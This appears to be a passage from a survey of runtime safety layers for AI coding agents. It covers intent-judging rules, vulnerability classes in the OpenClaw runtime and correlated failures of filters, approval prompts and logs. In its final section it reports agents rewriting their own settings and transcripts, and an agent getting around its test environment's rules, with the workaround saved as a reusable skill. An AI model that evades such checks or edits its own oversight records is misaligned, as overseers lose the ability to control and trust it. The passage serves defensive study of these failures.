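These numbers only weakly support the conclusion, because it is easy to think of a rule that would have stopped an accident once the details are known. The judgements also don't account for the harmless actions that such rules would have blocked, or for whether anyone would have written the rules in advance. The incidents do show that many failures passed through a point where software could have intervened.

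The premises are good reasons to add runtime protections, but weaker reasons to rely on them instead of training. Some protections that Ng and colleagues recommend, such as classifiers, are trained models, so the first two premises apply to them too. The evidence requirement also comes too late to prevent a deletion, as Ng and colleagues acknowledge.

### Judging whether an effect was wanted

The main objection to the contract is that a rule written beforehand can't determine what the user wanted. The same deletion can be the purpose of one task and a disaster in another, so someone or something has to interpret the request. If a second model does this, safety depends on a model's judgement again.

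Other work supports this objection. Xiao and colleagues say that whether an action is harmful often depends on intent and context, so they leave the judgement to the agent. Agent libOS needs a person or program to set each task's limits, so misinterpreting the request can lead to the wrong limits.

Ng and colleagues reply that the contract covers only effects, and that a person should approve consequential actions that have no automatic check. In Anthropic's experiment, however, people approved most of the dangerous commands.

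The objection is strongest against rules that decide whether an action may go ahead. A fixed rule can handle effects that are almost never wanted, such as deleting an entire home directory. Snapshots and logs don't require anyone to judge the request beforehand, because the user can decide later whether a change was a mistake. But somebody still has to interpret the request before an action that nobody can undo and that is wanted in some tasks but not others, such as sending an email.

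### Faults in the runtime's own code

These protections also assume that the runtime enforces its rules correctly. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Local LLM Agents as Vulnerable Runtimes*, studied 446 flaws in OpenClaw's source code that its maintainers had already disclosed. They divide such flaws into five classes:

- The runtime puts outside text into the agent's instructions or memory as if it were trustworthy.
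- It passes unsafe input to a shell, a file operation or an add-on.
- It fails to keep a tool inside its permitted folder or sandbox.
- It contacts an unsafe address or exposes a secret in a log or error message.
- It acts on a request without properly checking who made it and what they may do.

The maintainers and GitHub's reviewers rated 12 of the flaws critical, 134 high, 250 medium and 50 low. The most common specific weakness was a bypass of an authorisation check, with 77 cases.

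Many of these faults would be minor bugs in an ordinary program. They are more serious here because every part of the runtime has the user's full rights and no internal boundary contains a fault. A mistake in the code that loads add-ons can therefore expose the user's files and passwords even if the permission check is sound. A permission check can also fail because it runs after the action it should have prevented.

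Standard code-checking programs missed most of the flaws. Of 217 flaws the researchers set aside for testing, one program detected 22% and another 14%. Adding rules written for agent software raised these figures to 67% and 75%. The scoring was generous because it counted any warning in a file changed by the eventual repair as a detection. With the added rules, each program produced more than 3,400 warnings on OpenClaw's current code. The researchers checked 25 warnings from each program and found only 3 of each 25 correct.

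The count can't show whether OpenClaw is less safe than other agents, since more people may have looked for flaws in it. But the 617 problems that Nian and colleagues found in six other projects suggest that such faults are not unusual.

### When two layers fail together

If one safety layer misses 10% of harmful actions and a second also misses 10%, it is tempting to conclude that only 1% get past both. The general formula is:

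P(both miss) = P(first misses) × P(second misses, given that the first missed)

The answer is 1% only if the second layer is as good at catching the harms that the first missed as it is at catching harms in general. Out of 1,000 harmful actions, each layer misses 100, but the number missed by both can vary widely:

| How the failures are related | Harms missed by both |
|---|---|
| Independent | 10 (1%) |
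| The second misses half of what the first missed | 50 (5%) |
| Both miss the same harms | 100 (10%) |

Anthropic's approval experiment shows some dependence between two real layers. Auto mode allowed 116 of the 1,053 dangerous commands. Testers refused 13.6% of all the commands, so if the failures were independent, they would have refused about 16 of those 116, but they refused only 6. The dangerous commands that auto mode allowed were probably also harder for people to recognise as dangerous.

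Layers can fail together for several reasons:

- They lack the same information. Adding a text checker such as AgentTrust to AgentWall wouldn't reveal what a project's `make clean` deletes, because both judge the command's text.
- They depend on the same judgement. In AIR, the agent that caused an incident also decides whether it happened, repairs it and writes the rule against it. In CAPER, one verdict determines both whether the command's changes stand and whether the snapshot comes back, so a wrong approval defeats both protections.
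- They intercept actions at the same point. If a command bypasses AgentWall, the rules, the approval prompt and the log all miss it.
- The agent can alter them. *Ring-0 by Default* (2026) reports that all three agents it examined could rewrite their own settings when permission checks were off. An agent in that state could also rewrite its transcript, which the harness then trusted when the session resumed.

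A layer that learns from the agent can also preserve a failure. *Trust Is Not a Score* describes a reported incident in which an agent found a way around the rules of its test environment. The harness saved the method as a reusable skill, and later automatic updates improved it.

Ng and colleagues recommend several layers and say that each operates independently. Their formal result about combining layers also assumes independence. Its simplest form requires the layers to monitor entirely separate events and the checks on the evidence to be independent. But a command filter, an approval prompt and a log would all normally monitor the same shell command. Ng and colleagues offer another method for layers that share events, but checking the combination can become much harder as the number of layers grows.

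Adding another check of the same kind may therefore help less than its miss rate suggests. A backup that the agent has no credentials to delete is more likely to survive a harness failure, because it doesn't depend on the harness's code or an approver's judgement.
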